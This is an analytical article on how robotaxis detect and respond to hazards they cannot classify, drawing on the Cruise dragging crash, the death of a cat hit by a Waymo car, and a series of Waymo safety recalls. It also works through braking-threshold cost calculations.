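The rows on hanging barriers, holes and exhaust draw on published accounts. The others are illustrations.

| Hazard | Likely result | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Thin chain across a car park entrance | Too few points to form a cluster | Sensor |
| Half-lowered barrier arm | Dropped as an overhead structure | Definition |
| Hole or trench | Nothing above the road, so no obstacle | Definition |
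| Deep standing water | Missing points, or a flat surface | Both |
| Glass door | Free space, because the beams pass through | Sensor |
| Exhaust vapour | A solid obstacle | Sensor |
| Drifting plastic bag | An obstacle, correctly, but a harmless one | Definition |
| Closed lane | Free space between the cones | Definition |

The chain is hard to detect mainly because of the lidar's limited resolution. The lidar used for DriveOSS spreads 128 beams over 45 degrees, so at 30 metres the rows are about 18 centimetres apart, and a chain 2 centimetres thick can hang between two of them.

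The software could ignore the barrier arm even if the arm reflected plenty of light. In *Towards Full Automated Drive in Urban Environments* (2017), a cluster counted as an obstacle only if its centre was close to the road surface and it exceeded a minimum size. A car needs some such rule to drive under bridges. *A LiDAR-based real-time capable 3D Perception System for Automated Driving* (2020) points out that software must separate overhanging structures from the ground to detect a car in a tunnel or under a tree. The safe height depends on the vehicle, because an arm that clears a low sports car could go through the windscreen of a lorry.

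Otsuki and colleagues ran into several of these problems while adapting Autoware for large dump trucks on construction sites. On rough terrain, the system reported bumps as obstacles with one set of ground-removal thresholds and removed rocks along with the ground with another. A newer method, GSeg3D, did better in the scene they show, separating a mannequin, a vehicle and plants from uneven ground.

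Separating ground from obstacles more accurately isn't enough to determine where a truck can drive. Otsuki and colleagues give the example of a truck that can cross a rut 30 centimetres deep but should avoid a rock 30 centimetres high. They argue that the software should detect holes, trenches and drop-offs as obstacles in their own right. Whether a particular hole matters depends on the vehicle's shape, load and speed.

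At the sites studied, dust and exhaust produced lidar points that looked solid. The lidar captured more of what lay behind the dust when the researchers set it to report the last echo of each pulse instead of the strongest one. They then deleted points with weak echoes, except those on the ground. Cones and a mannequin behind a dust cloud still returned strong echoes, so the filter kept them. It might delete a black suitcase, though, because the ground behind the dust returned echoes as weak as the dust's.

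A plastic bag needs a different solution, because it occupies space and even a perfect sensor would report it. To drive through it safely, the car has to infer that the bag weighs almost nothing, which is close to recognising what it is.

A car with accurate sensors and a correct map of free space can still drive into a closed lane. Road workers may place cones 10 metres apart, which leaves a gap that a car fits through easily. The cones mean that the lane is closed, and measuring the space between them can't reveal that. DriveOSS doesn't test for this failure because its outliers are physical objects.

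### Do end-to-end driving models need a class list?

An end-to-end model learns to turn sensor data directly into a planned path or steering commands. Its supporters can argue that it needs no class list, or even a definition of an obstacle. If human drivers in the training data moved over before a row of cones, the model can learn to move over too, without anyone labelling "cone" or "closed lane". The drivers' behaviour shows which things matter, including those that are hard to describe.

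Some recent results support this. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) trained a small planner on 250,000 samples from a Waymo dataset of rare situations such as roadworks. It planned paths from one front camera, the car's past motion and the intended route, without an intermediate step of labelling objects. These paths were on average 1.40 metres from the recorded ones, slightly closer than the 1.48 to 1.50 metres of three other planners. It also had the best average score from human raters, 7.77 compared with 7.69 and 7.65 for two of the others.

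So a planner can do well on unusual scenes without a class list. But the test compared planned paths with recordings and never let the model drive, so it couldn't show how small errors build up. *DriveSafer* (2026) reports that end-to-end models with strong average scores still have a long tail of catastrophic failures, and adds a step that rejects infeasible paths.

End-to-end models also move the gaps from the class list into the training data, where they are harder to find. An assessor can quickly see that "horse" is missing from a class list, but to check an end-to-end model, they would have to search the recorded drives for horses and then test whether the model had learned anything from them. Even if none of the recorded drivers met a loose horse, the model may still generalise from dogs or cyclists, and an assessor can't tell this from the recordings alone.

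Data is even scarcer away from ordinary roads. Otsuki and colleagues hope to move their dump trucks to an end-to-end model eventually, but they say such models need a lot of data and there is little from construction sites. For now, they plan to keep separate modules while they collect more.

Developers still tend to rely on lists of known hazards when they evaluate these models. *UniUGP* (2025) turns the labels in existing hazard datasets into true-or-false and multiple-choice questions for an end-to-end model, such as whether a video contains small, unusual objects. This is a sensible way to check for known hazards, but it covers only hazards that someone has already labelled.

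A model can also learn a shortcut. Gagvani and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model can score well on tests against recorded drives using only the car's past motion, since a car that has been going straight usually continues to. In their own planner, they varied the camera image, the route and the past motion separately. The image accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the planner's internal features on its own and another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs. The route and past motion accounted for the remaining two-thirds or so. Their large share isn't necessarily a fault, because a planned turn should change the path whatever the camera shows, but these figures don't measure whether the planner would react to an obstacle such as a sofa.

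Researchers used a tool that breaks a network's activity into simpler features, and found some that responded when they edited a traffic light or a stop sign in the image. Strengthening individual features changed the planned braking or steering in predictable ways. An assessor could use the same method to insert a sofa into thousands of street scenes and see whether the planned path changes, but would still have to choose which objects to insert.

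## Deciding how a machine should act on something it cannot identify

When a car detects something it can't classify, its software still has to select a response. The safety of a fallback class therefore depends on the behaviour attached to it. Uber's software predicted that anything labelled "other" would stay still. Cruise, a robotaxi company, had a more cautious rule for collisions. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate a 2023 crash in San Francisco, found that the software responded to hitting an unclassified object as if it had hit a pedestrian. The car in that crash still dragged a woman along the road, because the software had wrongly located her beside the car when she was in front of it.

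### Six possible responses

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph at dusk. Its sensors detect a low shape near the kerb 40 metres ahead, about three seconds away. The shape fits none of the system's classes and could be a bin bag, a dog or a child crouching to pick up a ball.

The software can predict where an object will go from how it has moved so far, without identifying it. This requires a clear view and a few moments of tracking, and it fails if the object suddenly changes course. Prediction can also fail when the software relies on expected behaviour instead of visible movement. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) records a collision that March between one of its cars and a San Francisco city bus. According to InsideEVs, the rear section of the bus had blocked the car's view of the front section. When the bus slowed, the software still predicted that it would keep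 going, based on what it expected the front section to do, and the car braked too late.

The car can also leave more room around the object. But a 2-metre-wide car in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane can move over by only about 75 centimetres before it leaves the lane. Moving further may put it in the path of oncoming traffic.

Slowing from 30 to 20 mph cuts the braking distance by more than half and gives the sensors more time to get a better view, but it helps little if the car then drives into the hazard. In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 of its automated driving systems because, according to NHTSA (2026), they could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads.

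If there is enough room, stopping keeps the car from hitting the shape, but a vehicle behind may run into the car. Some places, such as level crossings, are also dangerous to stop in. If the shape is still unidentified a minute later, someone or something has to decide when the car can move again.

A remote operator can help with that, but usually not while the car is moving, because at 30 mph it travels 67 metres in five seconds, well past the shape. Even when the car is stopped, the operator needs a working connection and a camera that shows the right area.

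Handing control to a person in the driver's seat also takes time, and a robotaxi has no driver to take over. Exponent cites research that drivers need about 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, during which this car would travel 27 to 40 metres. Those figures are for people already driving, and someone who has been watching a screen will probably take longer.

When a car detects a shape by the kerb that it cannot identify, a reasonable default is to slow down and move over immediately, and to stop if the shape approaches the lane. If the car has stopped and the way ahead is still unclear, it can call a remote operator.

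### When to brake

Braking for every unfamiliar object would be intolerable, and never braking for one would be dangerous. Designers can set a threshold between the two by comparing costs. Let *p* be the probability that the object is a real hazard, *C* the cost of a collision and *F* the cost of braking needlessly. If the car doesn't brake, its expected cost is *p* × *C*. If it does, its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*, assuming that braking prevents the collision. The car should brake when:

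*p* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, so *p* > *F* / (*F* + *C*)

If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as needless braking, the car should brake whenever the probability that the object is dangerous exceeds 1 / 1,001, or about 0.1%. It should therefore brake even if there is a 99.8% chance that the object is harmless.

Traffic close behind raises the threshold for hard braking. Suppose hard braking in front of a van carries a 2% chance of a rear-end crash with a loss of 500. This raises the expected loss from needless braking from 1 to 11. With a loss of 1,000 for hitting a real hazard, the threshold becomes 11 / 1,011, or 1.1%. The van could also hit the car when the hazard is real, but including that loss hardly changes the result. An object with a 0.5% chance of being a real hazard would justify hard braking on an empty road but not in front of the van.

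A crash report submitted to NHTSA (2025) describes a collision in Arizona involving a Waymo car, a cat that had begun to enter its lane, and then an SUV. The report lists the Waymo's speed as 0 mph, so it may have stopped for the cat before the SUV ran into it.

Gentler responses have lower thresholds because they do less harm when unnecessary. If easing off the accelerator does 0.05 units of harm when unnecessary and prevents half the expected harm, or 500 units, when needed, it is worthwhile when *p* is above 0.05 / (0.05 + 500), or 0.01%.

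| Response | Cost if needless | Harm prevented if the hazard is real | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease off | 0.05 | 500 | 0.01% |
| Brake hard on an empty road | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Brake hard with a van close behind | 11 | 1,000 | 1.1% |

Frequent false alarms lower the probability *p* that any particular alarm is real. The hypothetical detector described earlier, which raises about 5,300 false alarms for each true one, gives *p* ≈ 0.02%. That is enough to justify easing off but not braking hard. The two extra checks cut the ratio to about 14 to 1, which raises *p* to 7%, and the car should then brake hard even with the van behind it.

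Second, each false alarm does more harm when false alarms are frequent. Without the extra checks, the car would ease off 100 times an hour. Passengers would complain, and drivers behind might start overtaking dangerously. If this doubled the harm from each needless response, the threshold for easing off would rise to 0.02%, and doing so would no longer be clearly worthwhile.

The formula is also hard to apply when the threshold is very low. Many people would consider a death far worse than 1,000 needless stops. If they set *C* at a million, the threshold falls to one in a million, a probability no current classifier can reliably estimate. A detector that labels an elephant a cow with 96% confidence can't be trusted to tell a 0.0001% chance of a person from a 0.01% chance. Developers therefore also need fixed rules for the most serious cases, such as never moving off when a person may be under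 the car.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi was waiting at a red light next to a human-driven Nissan. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path, and its driver fled.

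The timeline combines Exponent's findings with Koopman's analysis in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). Times are in seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −38.3 | Software detects the woman, labels her a pedestrian and starts tracking her |
| −2.9 | Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | Software loses track of her, then detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane; the robotaxi is about 6.5 metres from the point where it will hit her |
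| −0.3 | Software labels her a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | Robotaxi, at 19.1 mph, begins to brake and steer away |
| 0 | Robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph; software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | Left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | Robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | Robotaxi moves off to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | A difference in wheel rotation triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | Robotaxi stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

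Class-free detection helped in this case. Koopman points out that the robotaxi braked because it detected occupied space ahead and treated the obstacle as a possible person, even though it was no longer tracking the woman reliably.

The robotaxi braked too late to avoid the woman, and whether it could have avoided her is disputed. Exponent calculated that it would have had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact. Koopman concludes that it had time to stop, but she landed in the lane 0.78 seconds before impact, so it would have had to react instantly.

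His criticism of the robotaxi's earlier behavior is stronger. It sped up by about 8 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be clear by the time it arrived. She was, but the extra speed left less time to react to anything unexpected. The software also tracked both the woman and the Nissan without accounting for the possibility that they might collide.

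By Exponent's figures, the robotaxi's last chance to brake came 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit the pedestrian, which is plenty of time for software designed to respond to a collision in the next lane. Those figures are hard to reconcile with Exponent's conclusion that the impact might have been unavoidable even if the robotaxi had reacted to the first collision. Readers can't check all of Exponent's reasoning because the published version is heavily redacted, as Smith objects in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*. Smith also describes Exponent as known for working with defendants.

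### Why the software did not represent a person under the car

After a collision, Cruise's software chose between stopping in place and pulling over. The choice depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed.

The software cautiously treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable road user, a term for people outside vehicles. Exponent therefore found that the unstable "pedestrian" label did not contribute to the decision to pull over.

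The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn’t Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was* (2024) quotes Exponent's explanation that the car's own body hid most of the woman from the lidars just before impact. They could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software wrongly placed her at the side of the car, so it registered a side impact and had the car pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

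A mistake in the map made this worse. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, where a pull-over was supposed to end, but the map marked the edge of that lane incorrectly. With a correct map, the robotaxi might have stayed where it was despite the error about the impact.

The software did not determine that someone was under the car, although other evidence was available. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The anti-lock brakes activated as the front wheel ran over her, and traction control activated as her body resisted the car's movement.

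In notes on the wider investigation, Luu reports that the software attributed the difference in wheel rotation to a failed wheel-speed sensor. That diagnosis was wrong, but it stopped a manoeuvre that could have continued for 100 feet.

The system's class list included pedestrians, but the system failed to represent a pedestrian under the car. Koopman compares the loss of tracking to forgetting someone whom another vehicle has just hit a few feet away. A safer design could keep a record of any person who disappears close to the car and prevent the car from moving until a sensor or an operator has accounted for them. This would sometimes delay the car for someone who had already walked away, so the rule should apply only to the area immediately around the car.

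The Autopian reports that after the crash, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether the company should ground its fleet until its cars could better detect people underneath them. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided against it, and the chief executive called the crash an "edge case".

Cruise's dealings with regulators were a separate failure. According to the company, its staff did not point out the dragging in meetings the next day. California suspended its driverless permits three weeks later.

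### Why stopping in place would have been safer

The car industry uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that despite the name, the remaining risk need not be minimal. Pulling over is often sensible after a minor collision, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another collision. The San Francisco robotaxi had little to gain from pulling over because it was already in the outermost lane.

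The braking formula also applies to moving off. If driving over someone is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly, a stationary car should move only if the chance that a person is in its way or underneath it is below about 0.1%. This robotaxi had just hit something that its rules required it to treat as a person, and it had no reliable estimate of where that person was. Exponent acknowledges that an alert human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would have investigated before driving on.

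The robotaxi waited about a twentieth of a second before moving off. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. A slightly longer wait would have given them a chance to intervene, though they might not have understood the scene in time. Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation could not establish exactly what they saw.

Waiting would also have let the emergency services decide what to do next. When they arrived a few minutes later, they asked the remote staff to keep the car still, and firefighters freed the woman with heavy rescue equipment. Staying put would have prevented the injuries from the dragging, though not those from the Nissan or the robotaxi's front wheel.

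Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) states that the updated software would have kept the car stationary. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that, with the old software, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even a risk that rare justifies a short wait after a collision.

### The space beneath and beside a car

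A car about to leave the kerb can also lose sight of something low to the ground. On 27 October 2025, a Waymo car killed KitKat, a cat that lived in a San Francisco shop. The car had stopped to pick up passengers when the cat went under its front end.

According to The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025), security footage shows a woman crouching in front of the car and trying to coax the cat out. The cat moved towards the back, and a rear tyre hit it as the car pulled away. Waymo said the woman had moved out of the car's path before it pulled away. A crash report submitted to NHTSA (2025) gives the car's speed as 5 mph and confirms that the automated system was driving.

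Waymo confirmed that its cars have no sensors underneath. The published accounts don't establish whether the software detected the cat before it went under the car, or how it labeled the cat, so they provide no basis for blaming the accident on a missing animal class. A car with an excellent cat detector could have had the same accident if its software didn't record that the cat had gone underneath and not come out.

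The woman knew the cat was there but had no quick way to tell the car to wait. The only official option for someone outside was to scan a code on the car, which opened a web page with contact details. Matthew Wansley, a law professor quoted by The New York Times, thinks the software probably couldn't recognize her crouching and looking under the car as a possible sign of a problem.

Changing Lanes' *The Death of KitKat* (2025) argues that sensors low on a car get dirty and damaged, and that a 15-second check before each departure would hold up buses and cyclists. It also considers limiting cars to 5 km/h for the first three metres. Covering that distance would take about two seconds, less than a second longer than at the 5 mph in the crash report, but it isn't clear that the lower speed would have saved the cat.

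### The cost of stopping too often

Frequent stops can disrupt traffic, which is a strong argument against them. Before the 2023 crash, Cruise's cars had repeatedly blocked streets and obstructed emergency crews in San Francisco. Koopman suggests that criticism of those incidents may help explain why the company designed its cars to clear the lane so quickly after a collision.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed in December 2025, describes how a feature meant to keep the company's cars from holding up priority vehicles, such as buses, created a danger. A car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it might be in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle. It could then drive on while the bus still had its stop arm out or its lights flashing, when children might be crossing.

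The standing-water recall of May 2026 is also evidence against always keeping traffic moving, because a car that slows but still drives into floodwater can lose control. Neither recall measures how often stationary robotaxis delay ambulances or fire engines, so they are weak evidence about how much harm those delays cause.

Under the formula, driving on at a 10% chance of hitting someone is the better choice only if a needless stop costs more than 111, on the scale where a collision costs 1,000. Delaying a few commuters for a minute costs far less than that. Even if one stop in 1,000 held up an ambulance, and each such delay cost as much as a collision, the average cost of a stop would rise only from 1 to 2, and the threshold from 0.1% to 0.2%.

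If an ambulance is already behind the car with its siren on, the penalty for stopping could be several hundred. The car should then move on slowly or pull over if the obstacle ahead is probably a plastic bag.

The harm a stop causes also depends on how long it lasts. A two-second pause while the sensors get another view rarely matters, but a car that blocks a narrow street for half an hour can keep a fire engine from reaching a house. An operator can shorten stops by having enough remote staff to answer quickly and by giving firefighters a way to move the car themselves. Having the car drive on automatically after a set time is much riskier because whatever made it stop may still be there.

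Stopping in place after hitting a possible person would add very little to the delays. When NHTSA investigated Cruise's cars, it analysed 2,759 reports of conflicts with pedestrians and other relevant behaviour, and only five involved a collision with a pedestrian (*ODI Resume*, 2025). Cars would also stop after hitting unclassified objects, but far less often than if they had to stop for every unknown object they detected.

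## Finding missing categories after release: robotaxi safety recalls

Some gaps in a robotaxi's software appear only after it starts carrying passengers. When a manufacturer in the United States learns of a safety defect, it must file a *safety recall* with NHTSA that describes the defect and the remedy. Waymo has filed at least eight since early 2024, which together give a dated record of situations its large fleet handled badly on the road.

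Waymo rarely takes cars off the road for a recall, because it owns the whole fleet and updates the software wirelessly. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that the law requires a recall even for a defect the manufacturer has already fixed, so Waymo often files after sending out the update. The filing date can therefore be much later than the problem. In May 2025, Waymo filed the recall over crashes into gates and chains, but those crashes happened between 2022 and 2024, and every car had the new software by late December 2024.

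### Eight recalls and their causes

The third column uses the four forms of failure described at the start: the system ignored the object as background, forced it into a known class, gave it a harmless fallback class, or recognised it but missed its state, behaviour or setting.

| Trigger and filing date | Vehicles | Form of failure | Interim measure | Final fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towed vehicles, February 2024 | 444 | State not modelled | None reported | Software, by 12 January 2024 |
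| Poles, June 2024 | 672 | Closest to a harmless fallback | None reported | Software and map, May and June 2024 |
| Gates and chains, May 2025 | 1,212 | Probably ignored as background; possibly a sensor limit | None reported | Software, by late December 2024 |
| Stopped school buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | None; wrong prediction and wrong priority | None; Waymo declined to suspend service in school districts | Software, by 17 November 2025; NHTSA is checking whether it worked |
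| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | None; fault of response | Limits by weather and location | In development at the time of filing |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Setting not recognised, wrong priority, or both | Freeway driving restricted | Software and operating changes, by 29 June 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Probably the setting again | All driverless freeway trips halted | In development |
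| Police hand signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | Closest to a missing state | None reported | Software, by 6 November 2026 |

The towed-vehicle recall followed two crashes in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards, at an angle across a turn lane and a traffic lane, when a Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo said its software predicted the pickup's motion wrongly because the two trucks persistently faced different directions. A pickup normally moves the way it faces, so the software had to recognise both that it was a vehicle and that another vehicle was pulling it. According to NHTSA, Waymo had updated every affected car by 12 January 2024.

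The pole recall covered both the software and the map, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024). An empty Waymo car had hit a telephone pole in a Phoenix alley. The car had detected the pole, but Waymo said its software had given it too low a score for the damage a collision would do. A fallback class can be dangerous for much the same reason, because a system can detect an object and still underestimate the damage from hitting it.

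Crashes into gates and chains are harder to classify. NBC Washington reports at least seven low-speed crashes in which the software failed to detect thin or "semi-stationary" objects. The software may have discarded them as background, but a thin chain can also return too few lidar points for any software to find.

Adding a class would not have helped in the flood case. On 20 April 2026, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away.

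The June filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), leaves the cause open. It says Waymo's software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. Failing to recognise the zone would be a failure of perception. If a car recognised the zone but entered it to avoid another hazard, the fault lay in its response.

The hand-signal recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026, which AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes based on the filing. A Waymo car stopped when an officer directing traffic signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's view. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction. The software had recognized the signal but stopped applying it once the officer was out of sight. Cruise's software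 made a similar error in San Francisco when it lost track of a woman who had just fallen in front of the car.

The recalls filed up to May 2025 all concern solid objects. Apart from the flood recall, the later ones concern rules that other traffic must follow because of a bus, a row of cones or a police officer. Eight recalls are too few to show a trend, and Waymo's move onto freeways probably explains part of the change. But none of the later recalls involves towed vehicles, poles or gates, while closed freeway lanes led to a repeat recall within six months.

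### From incident to repair

The filings describe similar procedures. After someone detects an incident, engineers search the fleet's records for others like it. The company may restrict where and when the cars drive while the engineers change the software, and it then has to verify that the change worked.

Waymo's own monitoring caught the first known school-bus event, on 22 September 2025. A car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm, and the police issued no citation. In other cases, outsiders noticed the problems. Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS News that on his ride in May 2026 he saw construction signs, lights and distant police, and then felt the car speed up (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

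Reports from outside are especially useful when the software has misread the whole situation. If a car mistakes a closed lane for an open one, its log may show a smooth trip with no hard braking and no call for help.

One incident can also lead regulators to look for others. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation in October 2025, after a Waymo car in Georgia drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off. The fleet had driven more than 100 million miles by then and was adding about 2 million a week. Brady (2025) reports that the agency concluded from this mileage and its talks with Waymo that the likelihood of earlier similar incidents was "high". NHTSA then asked about any alleged case of a car passing a bus that was loading, unloading or preparing to do so, or that had its stop arm out. The broad definition makes sense because a search limited to stop arms the software had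 detected would leave out any it had missed.

Engineers can find school buses in the records by searching for the label, but that search will miss a closed lane if the software labelled it open. They could instead compare the cars' routes with the road authority's list of planned closures, or search the recorded images with an open-vocabulary model, as the Mcity Data Engine does.

Restricting the operational design domain is the quickest remedy because it doesn't require the software to perceive anything new. Waymo used weather controls and map changes to limit driving on flood-prone, higher-speed roads on the day of the April incident, and filed the recall 16 days later. But someone still has to predict where the water will be. CBS News reports that in May, with those limits in force, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. The April limits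 applied to higher-speed roads, so they may not have covered some of those streets.

A restriction also means fewer trips for the company. Authorities in Texas asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but it declined because it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That restriction would have been fairly easy to define, since school buses run at known hours. A company couldn't define a similar restriction for hand signals, because an officer may start directing traffic at any junction where the lights have failed or two cars have crashed.

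Software changes can create gaps as well as close them. Waymo reports that the feature meant to keep its cars out of the way of buses had existed for some time without causing this problem. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, cars waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were blocking it and drove on. Testing the new prediction method alone could have missed this, because the danger came from how the older bus feature used the predictions.

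The June 2026 update improved recognition of freeway construction zones and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. It slowed the car whenever the software detected that it might be in one, which is a sensible precaution because recognition is imperfect. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone.

Verification has been the weakest step. Waymo says it validated the school-bus fix before installing it, and it finished the installation on 17 November 2025. The NTSB is nevertheless investigating incidents involving school buses in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, one of them with a bus on a special-needs route. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the agency said that most of the reported incidents happened after the fix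 was complete.

That statement alone doesn't show that the fix did nothing. The faulty release reached most cars in mid-September 2025, about nine weeks before Waymo finished the repair, while about 51 weeks passed between the repair and NHTSA's query. If incidents had continued at the same weekly rate, the later period would contain about this share of them:

51 / (9 + 51) = 85%

If the actual share was only slightly over half, the weekly rate fell by about 80%. Fleet growth and school holidays make this a rough comparison, and it assumes that NHTSA's count starts in mid-September. Even on the favourable reading, Waymo's cars kept passing stopped buses after the company had judged its fixes sufficient.

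### The second freeway recall

The spring dates come from Waymo's June filing, and the autumn incident counts come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | A car in Phoenix drives past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone |
| 19 April | Five more cars do the same |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviews the incidents and restricts freeway driving until it has changed its operations |
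| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software; freeway driving begins to resume on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars driverless Waymo cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files the second freeway recall |

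By mid-November, Waymo had also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited two events in particular. According to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026), three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, and a car tried to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280 on 6 November.

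Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains that in a traffic break, patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can overtake. This clears the road ahead for people removing debris or dealing with a crash. According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), several officers had to block the Waymo car with their own vehicles before it stayed back.

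The June repair was therefore incomplete at best. The DMV said the November incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action over those in May. The counts are similar, with 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. But the number of freeway miles driven is missing for both periods. If the cars drove twice as many miles in the autumn, the rate per mile fell by more than half. If the spring restrictions kept most of the cars off the freeways for part of those 38 days, the spring rate was higher than it looks.

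A quiet summer may have made the repair look better than it was. If there were no incidents between 25 June and 1 October, Waymo had 98 clean days. Cars can enter the same closure one after another, so days with incidents are a fairer unit than cars, and the spring had three such days in 38, or about one every 13 days. By the rule of three, 98 clean days put the 95% upper bound at:

3 / 98 ≈ one such day every 33 days

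The summer was good evidence of an improvement, but it could not rule out problems about once a month. The evidence was weaker if freeway service resumed gradually. Waymo's filing dates the first return to 25 June, while Freedom Bunker dates the cars' return in Phoenix to 29 July.

Part of the explanation may be that Waymo defined the problem too narrowly. The June remedy concerned construction zones, and its improved response to emergency vehicles applied when the car detected that it might be in one. It may therefore not have applied to the traffic break on Interstate 280, where police were holding back traffic so that debris could be cleared. The November recall concerns closed freeway lanes, a broader category that includes lanes closed for crashes as well as roadworks and is closer to what the car needs to detect.

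A narrow definition can't explain Route 101, though, because that closure was for construction. The software may have failed to recognise the closure, or recognised it but given more weight to some other hazard. Published accounts don't establish which happened, and fixing one problem would do little to fix the other.

### Half a million trips a week

Freedom Bunker quotes Waymo as providing more than half a million trips a week. Suppose that a particular situation arises once in every million trips, such as a firefighter waving cars over a hose. The fleet will meet it on average every:

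1,000,000 / 500,000 = 2 weeks

A taxi driver who makes 20 trips a day, 300 days a year, would need about 167 years to make a million trips, so most drivers will never encounter a situation that occurs once in a million trips. The fleet will encounter it 26 times a year.

Testing before release is unlikely to reveal a situation that occurs once in a million trips. A programme of 100,000 test trips has about a 90% chance of never meeting it. The public service then makes 4 million trips in eight weeks, which gives about a 98% chance of meeting it at least once. Passengers and other road users will therefore nearly always be present at the first encounter with a situation this rare, however carefully the company tests.

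The time a repair takes also matters more as the fleet grows. Waymo took eight weeks after the first known school-bus event to fix every car. At the current number of trips, a situation that occurs once in a million trips would arise about four times in that period. The hand-signal fix took 26 weeks from the crash, long enough for about 13 such encounters. According to InsideEVs, Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, about four and a half times the number in the November recalls. If each car makes as many trips as now, the same situation would arise about every three days, or some 58 times in 26 weeks. Waymo would need faster repairs or more interim restrictions to keep the number of unprotected encounters from rising.

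Real encounters cluster in time. Twelve of the 13 freeway incidents in spring 2026 happened on two days. A closed lane stays closed for hours, and every car that reaches it runs much the same software, so the next car may repeat the first one's mistake. The two cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup within minutes. A safety committee that meets the next day is too late to prevent these repeats, so the fleet also needs a quick way to keep other cars away from a place where one has just had trouble.

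### What Waymo's crash record supports

Waymo's best defence is its crash record. Potter reports the company's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human-driven vehicles. Waymo put the reduction in serious-injury crashes at 91% in November 2025 and 92% in June 2026, so its record on this measure has not worsened as the fleet has grown.

These are the company's own comparisons, but outsiders broadly agree with them. Brady reports that analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the newspaper's analysis of federal data found the crash rate per million miles was falling. Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the company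 also had many more cars on the road.

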